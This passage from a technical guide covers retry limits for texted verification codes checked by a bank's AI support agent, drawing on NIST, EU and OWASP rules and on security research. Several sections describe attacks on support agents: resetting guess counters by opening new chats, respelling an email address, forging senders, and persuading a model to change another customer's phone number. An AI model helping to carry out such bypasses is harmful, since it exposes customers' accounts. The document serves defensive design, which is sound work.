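Commercial login products have similar resets. Strivacity's *Brute-force protections* states that its counters for temporary and permanent locks both return to zero after a successful login or when a temporary lock expires. If so, someone who waits out each temporary lock never reaches a permanent lock set at a higher number of failures. An example configuration in Duende Software's *Security Considerations* blocks the user for 5 minutes after the first lockout, 15 minutes after the second and an hour after each later one. The product counts lockouts since the last successful login, so a login by the owner brings the next block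 back down to 5 minutes.

The bank needs a second counter to enforce a *long-run limit*. This counter records every failure over a long period, such as a year, and successes don't reset it. Removing the reset from the first counter wouldn't work, because a customer who mistypes one code a month would reach a limit of three after three months. To set the long-run limit, the bank multiplies the yearly risk it will accept for one account by *N*. For a risk of one in 10,000 with six-digit codes, the limit is 100 wrong guesses a year. The thief can't improve the odds by spreading those guesses over more codes, days or conversations, but guessing at many accounts at once needs a separate defence.

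If a daily limit of three attempts resets at midnight, a stranger can make three guesses just before midnight and three just after. Counting attempts over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

### What the rules in force require

The best-known rules differ widely, and the number of failures they permit is a poor guide to how strict they are. NIST's limit of 100 is the highest, but when an account reaches it, the company must disable the login method, and the customer must register it again before using it. NIST says the figure balances the chance of a correct guess, for example in 100 attempts at a six-digit code, against the trouble of recovering an account. It calls 100 an upper bound, and agencies may set a lower limit.

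NIST is stricter with fingerprints and faces. After five failures in a row, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 it must turn the biometric check off. The limits double to 10 and 100 if the system can detect fakes such as a photograph held up to the camera. These checks need lower limits because NIST lets them wrongly accept up to one stranger in 10,000. If each attempt independently had that chance, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.005% for 50 guesses at a six-digit code.

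The European Commission's regulation allows at most five consecutive failures "within a given period of time" before a temporary or permanent block. It covers online access to a payment account, electronic payments and any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud, which would probably include changing a phone number in the bank's chat. It also requires at least two kinds of proof, so an EU bank would need something besides the texted code. The provider must alert the customer before making a block permanent and offer a secure way to regain access.

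The regulation doesn't define the period. The European Banking Authority's *Define what is "given period of time"*, a response to an industry group's question, leaves both the period and the length of a temporary block to each provider, based on its own risk assessment. If a provider blocks access after five wrong guesses, an attacker can make up to 1,825 guesses a year with a one-day block, or 43,800 with a one-hour block.

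The EU is preparing to replace these rules. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on a new payment regulation on 29 October 2026. Parliament still had to vote when Berryman (2026) wrote *Two EU sites, two clocks* a few days later. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect new technical standards on customer authentication 12 months after the regulation enters into force. A bank building its agent now should therefore work to the current limit of five.

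PCI DSS is the card industry's security standard for companies that handle card data. Version 4.0.1 requires a company to lock a user's account after at most 10 failed login attempts, for at least 30 minutes or until it has confirmed the user's identity (WithPCI, *8.3.4 Invalid authentication attempts are limited by*). The limit used to be six, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the purpose of requiring account lockout* (2014). Both limits are meant to stop an attacker from guessing passwords without interruption.

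OWASP also publishes ASVS, a checklist for secure applications. Version 4.0 allowed up to 100 failed attempts an hour on one account, according to OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*. The same entry lists other defences, including growing delays and a ban on the most common leaked passwords. In version 5.0, many requirements in the authentication chapter, OWASP's *V6*, build on the NIST rules.

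The table applies each limit to random six-digit codes for a year, assuming the stranger never stops, nobody notices, and the company adopts the loosest setting the rule permits. The EU sets no minimum block length, so the table shows two possible lengths.

| Rule | Limit on failures | Guesses in a year | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, no login by the owner | 100 in a row, then disabled | 100 | 0.01% |
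| NIST, owner logs in daily | 100 in a row, reset each day | 36,135 | 3.5% |
| EU, one-day block | 5 in a row | 1,825 | 0.18% |
| EU, one-hour block | 5 in a row | 43,800 | 4.3% |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | 10, then 30 minutes | 175,200 | 16% |
| OWASP ASVS 4.0 | 100 an hour | 876,000 | 58% |

The PCI DSS and OWASP limits mainly address passwords, so comparing them on six-digit codes is a little unfair. A good password has far more than a million possible values and can withstand 876,000 guesses. A six-digit code has only a million, so a bank that copied either limit into check_code would leave its customers exposed even though it complied with a respected standard. NIST's limit of 100 is the safest in the table if nothing resets the count, because it ends the guessing instead of pausing it.

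### How many tries honest customers need

The evidence that three tries are too few comes from research on passwords. Brostoff and Sasse (2003), in *Ten Strikes and You're Out*, argued that organisations should reconsider the usual three-strikes rule because people were struggling with a growing number of passwords and tying up expensive help desks. *You Have Three Tries Before Lockout* reached a similar conclusion using SimPass, a simulator that models how people handle passwords and how insiders and outsiders attack them. After checking that the simulator gave sensible results when users shared more passwords, the researchers varied the number of failures before a lock and concluded that a limit of three "might well be too stringent". That result depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

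Neither work covers texted codes, which people get wrong for different reasons than passwords. Someone who has forgotten a password may try the four or five they normally use, so a fourth or fifth try has a real chance of success. A customer with a texted code can read it from the screen, and usually gets it wrong by miscopying it or by reading an older message. A second look corrects a copying mistake, but more tries won't help a customer who is reading the wrong message.

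As a rough estimate, suppose customers miscopy one code in ten, and each try is independent of the last. Then 1% of them would get it wrong twice in a row, 0.1% three times and 0.001% five times. If 100,000 customers change their number through the chat in a year, a limit of three would turn away about 100 of them for copying mistakes, and a limit of five would turn away about one. The one-in-ten error rate is an assumption, and a bank should replace it with a figure from its own records. Either limit would also turn away some customers who read the code from the wrong message. The agent can help them by pointing out that only the newest code works.

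If check_code rejects malformed values without counting them, agent mistakes such as dropping a zero don't use up the customer's attempts. But the model may still use two attempts on one message, so a limit of one or two would give an honest customer very little chance to correct a mistake.

Common practice falls in the same range. According to OWASP's testing guide, websites typically lock an account after three to five failures, and Duende Software's product allows five tries at each one-time code.

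### A setting for the bank

The bank can keep its three tries, provided that it defines them precisely and adds a yearly total.

| Counter | Limit | What clears it | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent failures | 3 in a row within the last 24 hours, across all codes | A correct code, or time | No number changes through the chat for 24 hours |
| Yearly failures | 30 in the last 365 days | Only time, or a fresh identity check | No number changes through the chat until the customer proves their identity another way |

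The limit of three attempts a day gives a stranger a three-in-a-million daily chance of guessing the code. It is below the EU's maximum of five and lets an honest customer mistype the code twice and still succeed on the third try. The limit counts attempts across all codes, so requesting a new code doesn't give the stranger more guesses. If this were the only limit, a stranger could still make 1,095 guesses a year, with a 0.11% chance of success.

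The yearly total reduces that to 30 guesses and a 0.003% chance, or about one in 33,000, even if the owner enters correct codes every day. A stranger who uses all three tries each day reaches the yearly limit on the tenth day, so the bank should warn the customer well before then, as EU rules require before a permanent block. An honest customer who changes phone numbers once or twice a year will hardly ever come close to the limit. If the customer or a stranger does reach it, the customer has to visit a branch, which is inconvenient but much better than losing the account.

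Thirty would be too low if the bank also counted codes that customers use for everyday logins. A customer who logs in daily and miscopies one code in ten makes about 36 mistakes a year. A total of 100 would leave enough room for that customer and keep the yearly risk at one in 10,000, the same as under NIST's limit when nothing resets the count.

With the yearly total in place, the bank can be flexible about the daily limit. Raising it from three to five would let a stranger reach the total in six days instead of ten, which gives the bank less time to notice, but the stranger would still get only 30 guesses. To choose between the two limits, the bank should record how many wrong codes came before each correct one. If many customers succeed only on their third try, others who were turned away would probably have succeeded on a fourth, and five is the better limit. If hardly anyone needs a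 third try, the bank has no reason to allow more.

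## Deciding what the attempts are counted against

Every limit needs a *counter key*, the thing that the software counts failures against, such as a conversation, a network address or an account. The bank's limits of three wrong codes a day and 30 a year only work if every wrong code for one customer adds to the same count. If a stranger can start a new count by changing the key, the total number of guesses is

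limit per key × number of keys the stranger can use

Lowering the limit from five to three cuts this total by 40%. But if each new chat is a new key, the stranger can make up for that by opening more chats, so the choice of key matters at least as much as the limit.

| Failures counted against | How a stranger gets a fresh allowance |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Opens a new chat or calls again |
| Login session | Starts another session, or many at once |
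| Network address | Switches to another connection |
| Identifier as typed | Writes the same e-mail address another way |
| One-time code | Asks for a new code |
| Account | Has to wait until time or a successful login clears the count |

### Keys that a stranger can renew

If attempts are counted per conversation, an attacker can reset the count by starting a new one. This method is easy to adopt because the agent's software already stores each conversation separately. Automated phone lines often have the same weakness, since the count restarts with each call. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire report that an attacker who runs out of tries with a chat agent may be able to switch to the company's phone line, hang up after a few wrong answers and call again. In one case they took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a social security number.

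With three tries per call, a stranger needs at most 3,334 calls to find the right value out of 10,000, and about half as many on average. If each call takes two minutes, someone using ten phone lines can try every value in about 11 hours. Limiting each call to one try would only extend this to 33 hours. If the company instead limited the account to 30 failures a year, the stranger would have a 0.3% chance of success that year, however many calls they made.

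Microsoft had a similar flaw in its login sessions. Hason (2025), in *Oasis Security Research Team Discovers Microsoft Azure MFA Bypass*, describes how researchers tested the six-digit app codes that customers enter after their password. Microsoft allowed ten wrong codes in a session but didn't limit the number of sessions, so the researchers opened many at once. They had a 3% chance of guessing a code before it expired, which corresponds to about 30,000 guesses, or 3,000 sessions. The account owner received no warning. Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2024 with a much stricter limit that lasts about half a day.

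*HOTP Algorithm* (M'Raihi, 2005), a specification for one-time codes, requires any delay or lockout to apply across login sessions, because an attacker can guess in several sessions at once.

Network addresses are also easy to change. For *Towards Exploring Cross-Regional and Cross-Platform Differences in Login Throttling*, Cai, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues (2024) entered wrong passwords by hand on the websites and apps of 20 large services. X and Spotify's website blocked only the network address, so the researchers could continue from another one, which gave them five more tries on X. For this reason, OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet* advises companies to count failed logins against the account.

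An agent adds another problem because the request to check_code comes from the bank's own software. Unless that software passes on each customer's address, all customers appear to share one address, and a few customers' mistakes could block everyone.

An identifier that the customer types names the account under attack, but a limit that counts attempts against the exact text can be bypassed by writing the identifier differently. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found a service agent that counted guesses against the e-mail address exactly as the user had written it. The rules for e-mail allow some addresses to be written in more than one way, so the limiter treated another spelling as a new customer and allowed three more tries, although the spelling still led to the same mailbox and account. Similar mistakes are possible with phone numbers, which people write with or without a country code. The model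 can also cause the problem by accident if it tidies up an address in one tool call and copies it unchanged in the next.

### Whether a new code makes the guesses useless

The formula for fresh codes, given earlier, shows that generating a new code for each attempt only slightly reduces the stranger's chance of success. This contradicts Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, who write that new codes would make it futile to exploit this flaw.

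If every new spelling produces a new six-digit code and allows three guesses at it, the stranger needs about 231,000 spellings for an even chance of success. If the code never changed, the stranger would need about 167,000. New codes therefore raise the work by less than 40%, a small obstacle for someone who has automated the guessing.

The Microsoft case confirms this. The codes changed every 30 seconds, but Microsoft accepted each one for about three minutes. An attacker who failed to guess one code could start on the next, and according to Hason, the chance of success passed 50% after about 70 minutes.

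The remark is more accurate when the service has to send each code to the owner, who would notice 231,000 e-mails. Microsoft's customers had no such warning because an app on their phones generated the codes silently. Even when messages are sent, they only help if somebody acts on them, so a limit on the number of new codes is more dependable.

### Requests for new codes

The bank's send_code tool needs its own limit in software, because the model may send another code whenever a customer says the text hasn't arrived. This *resend budget* should be separate from the count of failures. If requests for a code counted as failures, a slow phone network could lock out a customer who had never entered a wrong code.

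A reasonable limit for the bank would be five codes a day, at least a minute apart. A customer who mistypes two codes and asks for a new one each time needs three, which leaves two for messages that never arrive. Without a limit, anyone who knows the customer's account details could make the bank send the customer hundreds of texts, and the customer might stop reading the messages that would reveal an attack. A stranger can still use up the five codes and prevent the customer from changing the number through the chat that day, but this is a minor nuisance.

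The bank must also decide whether the old code stays valid when it sends a new one. M'Raihi multiplies the chance of a lucky guess, *k*/*N*, by *s*, the number of codes the server would accept at that moment. M'Raihi includes *s* because the specification covers devices that produce a new code at each press of a button, so the server has to accept the next few codes in case the customer pressed the button by accident. Texted codes can create the same situation. If the bank sends five codes within ten minutes and all stay valid, *s* is 5, and three guesses have a 15 in a million chance of success instead of three in a million.

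If the bank cancels the old code whenever it sends a new one, *s* stays at 1, but a customer whose messages arrive late may type a cancelled code and lose a try. Alternatively, the bank can resend the same code until it expires, without extending its ten minutes. All the messages then contain the right digits, and the stranger gains nothing because the failures still add to one count.

The software has to count both failures and resends against the account. If it counted them against the typed address, a different spelling of the same address would reset both counts.

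### The account, found once by software

An *authenticator* is whatever a customer uses to prove who they are, such as a password, a fingerprint reader or the phone that receives codes. NIST applies its limit of 100 to failures with "a specific authenticator on a single subscriber account". The counter key in these rules is therefore the account and the authenticator together. M'Raihi likewise has the server keep a separate counter for each code-generating device.

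If the bank counts attempts separately for each authenticator on an account, rather than by account alone, the owner can still log in with a fingerprint after a stranger uses up the allowance for texted codes. But an account with texted codes, e-mailed codes and an authenticator app has three counts, so a stranger gets three allowances. The bank can cap the total by applying its daily limit to each authenticator and its yearly limit to the whole account.

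The yearly total also has to carry over when the user changes phones. The NIST rules treat changing the registered number as adding a new authenticator, which would start with no failures, so a total tied to the old phone would be lost.

The bank also has to decide whether wrong codes at login and wrong codes for a number change add to the same count. Airlock's *Failed factor attempts*, the documentation of a commercial login product, describes a counter for each method of proof, shared by every procedure that uses that method. Separate counts would give a stranger a new set of attempts for each procedure. A shared count would also include customers' everyday login mistakes, so the bank would need the yearly limit of 100 discussed earlier instead of 30.

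Whichever counts the bank keeps, ordinary software has to decide which account they belong to. In the bank's chat it could work like this:

1. If the customer has logged in to the bank's app, the software takes the account's internal number from the login. Otherwise the customer types an identifier, and a lookup program searches the customer database for it.
2. The software stores the internal number alongside the conversation, where the model can't change it.
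3. When the model calls send_code, check_code or change_phone, the software adds the stored number. None of the tools has a field for the account, so the model supplies only the six digits or the new phone number.
4. If the customer asks about a different account, the software runs the lookup again and discards any successful check for the previous one. The failures stay with the account they belong to.

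This solves the spelling problem without a list of every possible spelling. All spellings that the lookup matches to an account return the same internal number, so attempts using any of them add to the same count. There is no code to guess when a spelling matches no account.

It also guarantees that all three tools act on the same customer. If change_phone accepted an account number from the model, a stranger could pass the check with their own account and phone, then persuade the model to change somebody else's number. The retry limit wouldn't help, because the stranger would enter the right code on the first try. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found a related mistake in an agent that inserted the user's e-mail address, as typed, into a request for account data. The mail system and the company's database matched the same text to two different people, so an attacker could verify their own address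 and receive another customer's data.

When attempts are counted by account, a stranger who opens 100 chats about one customer gets three tries in total instead of 300, provided that the counter can handle simultaneous requests. Counting by account also covers *sub-agents*, which are additional model loops that an agent starts for part of a task. Each sub-agent has its own transcript, so a separate count for each agent would restart at zero. The software that starts a sub-agent should pass it the stored account number directly, because a number that the main agent writes into its instructions is only text from a model.

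### One total for every channel

A bank's customers can usually reach it by chat, e-mail, telephone or website, or by talking to a member of staff. If each channel has its own limits of three failures a day and 30 a year, a stranger who uses all five gets 15 guesses a day and 150 a year at the same account.

Large companies make this mistake even with only two channels. Cai and colleagues found that the Chinese services QQ, iQIYI and Bilibili each protected their website and app separately. On five of these six platforms, the researchers got past a block or an extra verification step by switching to the same service's other platform. The limits often differed between website and app too. LinkedIn's website allowed 20 wrong passwords and its app 15. Snapchat's app allowed all 25 that the researchers entered. They tested passwords on only 20 services, so the results don't show how common the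 problem is with one-time codes, but a stranger can get extra guesses at a code in the same way.

The remedy is for every channel to send its codes to one checking service, which keeps the only count. The EBA does not mention a separate allowance for each channel in its explanation of the EU limit of five failures.

The sender's address on an e-mail can be forged, yet Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found agents that accepted it as proof of who was writing. The bank can use the address to look up an account, as it can with a typed identifier, but the customer still has to enter a code, and a wrong code has to count as a failed attempt. A caller's telephone number can also be forged, so it is no better as proof and is a poor key for the attempt counter.

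It is easy to forget to count attempts made through human staff. If a clerk can see the correct code and compares it with what the caller reads out, no software records the wrong answers, and a friendly clerk may allow several. The clerk should instead type the caller's digits into the same checking service the agent uses and see only whether they match. This matters most when the agent hands a conversation over to a clerk. If the clerk starts counting from zero, a stranger who has used up three tries in the chat can get more by accepting an offer to speak to someone.

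### Accounts that don't exist

If a typed identifier matches no customer, the software has no account to count attempts against. The simplest program would either reply that it can't find the account or allow unlimited wrong attempts because no counter exists. Either response lets a stranger learn which identifiers belong to real customers, and a list of those is useful for later attacks.

OWASP recommends giving the same generic reply whether the account doesn't exist, the account is locked or the secret is wrong. The bank's agent could answer every request with "If those details match an account, we have sent a code." The tool has to return the same neutral result, since the model might repeat anything more specific. OWASP also warns that a difference in response time can reveal which case applies. Sending a text takes time, so the software should queue any message and reply immediately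 in every case.

If the agent tells customers how many tries remain, unknown identifiers need a count as well. The software can keep a temporary count under the typed identifier, reduce it after each code, and refuse further codes after three. A real account keeps the same count however its identifier is spelled, so if each spelling of an unknown identifier got a new count, a stranger could tell it from a real account. The software should convert identifiers to a standard form, for example by removing spaces and adding the country code, before it looks them up or counts anything.

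This is a lot of work for a chat that anyone can open, and general replies can confuse honest customers who mistype their own address. The bank can avoid the problem by offering number changes only to customers who have logged in to its app, because the login has already identified a real account.

### Retry settings in agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a *framework*, a library that runs the loop and provides common features. Many frameworks have a setting that limits retries or tool calls, but setting it to three would not be enough for the bank.

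The settings count different things. Strands Agents, for example, automatically repeats a request to the model when the model provider is limiting traffic. This transport retry is unrelated to the customer's codes. The framework can also rerun the agent until its answer passes a quality check, as described in Strands Agents' *GoalLoop*. Code in Classmethod's *How to detect and stop Strands Agents* adds a cap on calls to particular tools.

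Valerio explains in *Keeping Your AI Agents Under Control* that the PHP framework Neuron caps tool calls to stop an agent from repeating a failing call and running up costs. LangChain's *toolCallLimitMiddleware* offers one cap for a whole conversation and another for each run of the agent. Pydantic AI limits how many times the model may correct a failed tool call, according to Pydantic's *Retries*.

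| Setting | What it counts | When it restarts | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Agents, model retries | Requests that the model's provider throttled | Each turn | 6 attempts |
| Strands Agents, GoalLoop | Reruns until the answer passes a check | Each run | No limit |
| Classmethod's tool cap for Strands | Calls to each listed tool | Each run | No limit for unlisted tools |
| Neuron V2, Tool Max Tries | Calls to each tool | Each conversation | 5 calls |
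| LangChain, thread limit | Tool calls in the conversation | Each conversation | No limit |
| LangChain, run limit | Tool calls since the user's last message | Each user message | No limit |
| Pydantic AI, tool retries | Failed calls under each tool name | Each successful call | 1 retry, so 2 attempts |

None of these settings counts attempts per customer account. At best the count lasts for one conversation, so a stranger can reset it by starting another. The bank's phone line and website wouldn't share the count either, because they don't run inside the agent's framework.

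LangChain's run limit is especially easy to misread because the count restarts with every user message. If a developer sets it to three for check_code, the model can't submit a fourth code in response to one message. But people normally send each guess in a new message, so a stranger could keep guessing past the three attempts the developer might have intended.

Pydantic AI's setting has a different problem, because the framework usually doesn't count a wrong code as a failure. If check_code runs normally and returns "no match", the framework treats the call as a success and clears the retry count. The developer can make a mismatch count by having the tool raise an error called ModelRetry. However, the framework then adds "Fix the errors and try again" to the message it sends to the model, which is a bad instruction after a wrong guess at a secret. Even with that change, according to Pydantic,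 a tool that alternates between failure and success can fail many times in one run without using up its retry budget.

For an unreliable weather service, it makes sense to reset the count of failed attempts after a success or when a new conversation starts. A success suggests that the fault has gone, so the earlier failures no longer matter. When a retry limit protects a secret, wrong guesses have to stay in the count after the conversation ends, because a stranger may still be trying to guess it.

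The framework settings can still be useful alongside the bank's own counter. A LangChain run limit of two on check_code, for example, would let the model correct one badly formatted call but stop it from using all three of the customer's tries on a single message. The developer has to set this limit, because LangChain applies none by default.

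## Guessing spread over many accounts, addresses and services

A limit that counts failures by account works against a thief who wants one particular account, but a thief who will take any account can make a few guesses at each one and move on before reaching the limit. With three tries at each code and five codes a day, a thief has a 0.55% chance of getting into one account over a year. If the bank has a million accounts and the thief guesses at all of them at that rate, the thief would get into about 5,460 on average.

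With random codes, the expected number of stolen accounts is roughly the total number of guesses divided by the number of possible codes. How the thief divides those guesses among customers makes little difference.

| Limit on each account | Guesses a year at a million accounts | Expected stolen accounts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 a day | 5.5 billion | 5,460 |
| 3 a day | 1.1 billion | 1,094 |
| 100 a year | 100 million | 100 |
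| 30 a year | 30 million | 30 |
| 30 a year, with eight-digit codes | 30 million | 0.3 |

The bank's yearly limit of 30 gives a stranger a one in 33,000 chance at a single account, but across a million accounts it still allows about 30 thefts a year. Two more digits would reduce that to about one theft every three years. The bank can also add a *service-wide limit*, which caps total failures across all accounts.

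To set a service-wide limit on wrong codes, the bank needs to know how many honest customers enter. If 100,000 customers change their number each year and miscopy one code in ten, they enter about 11,000 wrong codes a year, or 30 a day. To make 30 guesses on every account within a year, a stranger would have to make about 82,000 a day. A limit of 300 wrong codes a day is ten times the normal level, so honest customers would rarely reach it, and it leaves strangers about 100,000 guesses a year. At that rate the bank would lose about one account every ten years.

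A service-wide limit affects everyone when it is reached. If the bank stopped all number changes after 300 failures, a stranger could block changes for every customer by entering three wrong codes on each of 100 accounts. It would be better to ask for stronger proof once the count passes 300, for example by accepting number changes only from customers who have logged in to the bank's app.

The bank should also watch the number of codes it sends. Making 30 million guesses at three per code takes ten million text messages, and the bank normally sends about 300 a day. This check doesn't work for codes that an app generates on the customer's phone, because the bank doesn't send them.

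### Popular passwords and leaked ones

Herley and Schechter (2019), in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale*, call many guesses at a few accounts "depth-first" and a few guesses at many accounts "breadth-first". Breadth-first guessing is far more productive against passwords than against random codes. Trying a few popular passwords on many accounts is called *password spraying*. Herley and Schechter report that about 100 passwords have repeatedly been found to cover around 5% of accounts in leaked data. Trying all 100 on a million accounts would therefore open about 50,000 of them, compared with about 100 for the same number of guesses at six-digit codes.

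The best remedy is to stop customers from choosing common passwords. NIST requires companies to check each new password against a list of common and leaked ones, and recommends a list long enough to cover what an attacker is likely to try before reaching the attempt limit. *Popularity is Everything* (Schechter, Herley and Mitzenmacher, 2010) proposed letting people choose any password that isn't already too popular with other users of the same service. If at most ten of a service's million customers can share a password, an attacker who tries it on every account will open at most ten. The drawback is that the service will occasionally refuse an honest customer's choice of password.

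*Credential stuffing* means taking usernames and passwords leaked from one company and trying them at another, where some people will have reused them. Nisenoff, Golla and colleagues (2023) compared a university's usernames with leaked data from hundreds of websites. They guessed the passwords of 32.0% of the accounts they could match, sometimes by slightly altering a leaked password. As with birth dates and postcodes, a retry limit gives little protection because the first guess is often right. A texted code does help, because the bank has only just created it and it can't be in an old leak.

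### One secret, hundreds of separate limits

Guesses can also be spread over companies when many of them check the same secret. Ali, Arief and colleagues (2017), in *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*, studied this with payment cards. They examined the payment pages of 389 popular websites and tested them with their own cards. Most sites had a sensible limit, with 276 allowing six to ten attempts, and only six had no limit. But each site counted only its own failures, so the researchers' software could continue guessing on another site. It found the expiry date and security code of all seven Visa cards in the test, and nothing stopped it in more than 11,000 guesses at security codes.

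The sites also checked different details, which made the guessing much easier. Some asked only for the card number and expiry date, while others also asked for the three-digit security code. An expiry date has about 60 possible values and a security code has 1,000. Testing them separately takes at most 1,060 guesses, whereas testing them together could take 60,000. This is the same mistake as telling a customer whether the PIN or the code was wrong, but it resulted from differences between the sites rather than one company's design.

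Counting attempts centrally stopped the attack. When Ali and colleagues tried MasterCard cards, the card network detected the guessing after fewer than ten attempts, even when they were spread across several sites. The 47 sites that used 3D Secure, a system in which the customer's bank confirms the payment, were also safe because that bank receives every request for the card.

Individual sites could do little to stop guessing spread across many sites. Ali and colleagues warned 36 of the largest sites, and four weeks later eight had made changes. Three limited attempts from each network address, one limited attempts on each card, and two slowed their replies. The other two started checking the customer's address, which gave attackers another detail to test.

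These experiments are about ten years old. The EU has since required at least two kinds of proof for electronic payments, so card details alone are often no longer enough there. But the same flaw can affect support agents that ask for the last four digits of a social security number. If 100 companies each allow 30 failures a year, a stranger can make 3,000 guesses in a year, which gives a 30% chance of finding the digits even though every company's counter works as intended. No company can fix this by lowering its own limit, so the bank shouldn't use a secret that other companies also check.

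### How many websites limit guessing

Many websites don't even limit guesses at one account. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested 182 of the 500 most popular sites in the United States for *A Measurement Study of Authentication Rate-Limiting Mechanisms of Modern Websites*. They created accounts and had a program enter wrong passwords at intervals between 8 seconds and 17 minutes. On 131 sites (72%), the program could make 100 wrong attempts on one account without being blocked or given a puzzle, although on 19 of these it had to switch network addresses.

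When Lu and colleagues made one attempt every 8 seconds, 119 sites intervened before the hundredth attempt. On 84 of those sites, they got a new allowance of attempts by switching to another account, without changing their network address or clearing their cookies. Those limits may protect a single account well, but they don't cap the total number of attempts across accounts.

Five years later, *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies*, by Al Roomi and Li, reported a similar but automated test of about 18,000 sites. Only 24% showed any limit on failed logins, rising to 34% among the 10,000 most popular. Puzzles stopped the program from finishing on about half of the sites where it had an account, so the true share could be higher, but the researchers checked ten of those sites by hand and found that only three limited guessing. The two surveys used different methods, so they can't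 establish a trend, but they give no sign that limits became common between 2018 and 2023.

The Microsoft flaw described earlier allowed the opposite kind of attack, a huge number of guesses at one account. The attack that Hason describes ran at about 170 guesses a second and would need about 720,000 for an even chance of success. Microsoft released a temporary fix ten days after it acknowledged the report, and a permanent one three months later. Hason recommends that companies email the account owner when someone enters a wrong code. These emails produce few false alarms, because whoever reaches that step has already entered the right password. They would also let the bank's customers report attacks on their own accounts, but a thief who makes only one or two guesses at each account may not worry anyone enough to complain.

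### What real campaigns look like

Herley and Schechter cite Akamai, which carries traffic for many websites and classed 43% of the 8.3 billion login attempts it handled in November 2017 as password guessing. They also cite Wordfence, a WordPress security firm, which recorded over 20 million guesses a day in December 2016 and described more than 30,000 network addresses behind them. If those addresses sent most of the guesses, each sent several hundred a day on average, and a limit per address would have stopped many of them.

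Attackers now have far more addresses, often because they control many infected home computers and routers. *Why You Need Account-Based Rate Limits* (Romano, 2025) cites a campaign that made 107.9 million login attempts from 91.3 million addresses, an average of 1.2 per address. Even a limit of two attempts per address would have stopped very little.

Romano recommends limiting each account to two or three requests an hour. This prevents someone from rapidly guessing one customer's code, which is the case Romano describes, but it is far too loose to stop guessing spread over many accounts. Three guesses an hour add up to 26,280 a year on each account. With six-digit codes and a million accounts, a thief who used the whole allowance would get into about 26,000 accounts in a year.

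### Telling an attack from a busy day

A fixed limit of 300 failures works for the bank because honest failures are few and steady. In a service with more varied traffic, a busy day could produce as many failures as an attack. The share of attempts that fail is a better signal there than the number of failures, because nearly all of a thief's guesses are wrong.

Herley and Schechter assume that thieves rarely succeed and that honest customers' behaviour changes slowly. Under those assumptions, a simple estimate is possible. Let *f* be the share of honest attempts that normally fail, and *F* the share of all attempts that fail today. The share of today's attempts that come from thieves is then about

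(*F* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

Suppose customers submit 304 codes on a normal day and get 30 wrong, so *f* is about 10%. If a thief adds 150 wrong guesses, 180 of 454 attempts fail, and *F* is about 40%. The formula gives 33%, which matches the thief's 150 guesses out of 454. The 180 failures are still below the service-wide limit, so the bank would notice this attack only if it also watched the failure rate. A fault can also raise the rate, for example if text messages arrive late and customers enter old codes, so someone should investigate the cause.

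An estimate of this kind also helps the bank decide how to handle a single suspicious attempt. In an example from Herley and Schechter, failed logins with one of the 100 most common passwords make up 95% of attackers' requests and 0.5% of honest ones, so they are 190 times as common in attacks. If half of all traffic comes from attackers, the odds that such a request is an attack are 190 to 1. If only 1% does, the odds are about 1.9 to 1, and if the bank blocked all such requests, about a third of those blocked would come from honest customers.

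Machine learning doesn't remove this problem, because nobody can reliably tell whether a login request is legitimate, so there are no labelled examples to train on. Attackers also change their methods, so a model trained on last month's attacks is less useful. Herley and Schechter instead look for the part of the traffic with the fewest attacks and use it to learn how honest customers behave.

### Puzzles for unfamiliar devices

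Another approach is to make each guess take more work. *Securing Passwords Against Dictionary Attacks* (Pinkas and Sander, 2002) proposed using a *CAPTCHA*, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as typing out distorted letters. In the simplest version, everyone solves one before logging in. This makes breadth-first guessing take as much work as any other kind, but it annoys customers at every login and excludes some people with poor eyesight unless there is an audio alternative.

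A less burdensome version shows a puzzle only after someone has entered a wrong password on the account. Pinkas and Sander point out that an attacker can then make one guess at every account without solving a puzzle. They give the example of 100,000 users, half of whom choose their passwords from a list of 10,000 words. If those words are equally popular, trying one word on every account opens about five accounts.

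Their full protocol works like this:

1. After a successful login, the server leaves a cookie in the customer's browser. A customer who returns with that cookie rarely sees a puzzle.
2. If the password is right but there is no cookie, the server shows a puzzle before it grants access.
3. If the password is wrong and there is no cookie, the server shows a puzzle in a fixed share of cases, such as 5%. Otherwise it rejects the password immediately.
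4. The username and password together determine which wrong passwords lead to a puzzle, so repeating the same guess always gives the same result.

A person guessing passwords has to solve a puzzle to learn whether a guess was right, unless no puzzle appears, which means the guess was wrong. Alsaleh, Mannan and van Oorschot (2011) pointed out in *Revisiting Defenses Against Large-Scale Online Password Guessing Attacks* that if 5% of wrong passwords trigger a puzzle, a thief can rule out the other 95% without solving any.

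van Oorschot and Stubblebine (2006), in *On Countering Online Dictionary Attacks with Login Histories and Humans-in-the-Loop*, added a count of failed logins for each username. Once it passes a threshold, every login to that account requires a puzzle. This closes the free route for a thief who concentrates on one account, but the owner may also face puzzles because of a stranger's failures.

The protocol by Alsaleh and colleagues aims to spare account owners from solving puzzles when they log in. It treats a machine as known for 30 days after the owner has logged in from it, and recognises it by its network address or a cookie. By default, a known machine is allowed 30 failed logins without a puzzle. All unknown machines together are allowed three failures a day on each username, so a thief gains nothing by attacking one account from many addresses. After that, anyone using an unknown machine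 has to solve a puzzle before finding out whether a password was right.

These protocols give very different results when a thief makes three guesses at each of a million accounts in one day, from machines unknown to the server.

| Rule for showing a puzzle | When honest customers see one | Puzzles the thief must solve |
|---|---|---|
| Before every login | Always | 3 million |
| After a wrong password on the account | After their own mistake or a stranger's | 2 million |
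| Pinkas and Sander, 5% share | On a new device, and after a few mistakes there | About 150,000 |
| van Oorschot and Stubblebine, threshold above three | As above, and always on accounts with many failures | About 150,000 |
| Alsaleh and colleagues, default settings | On a new device, if strangers have used up the day's three failures | None |

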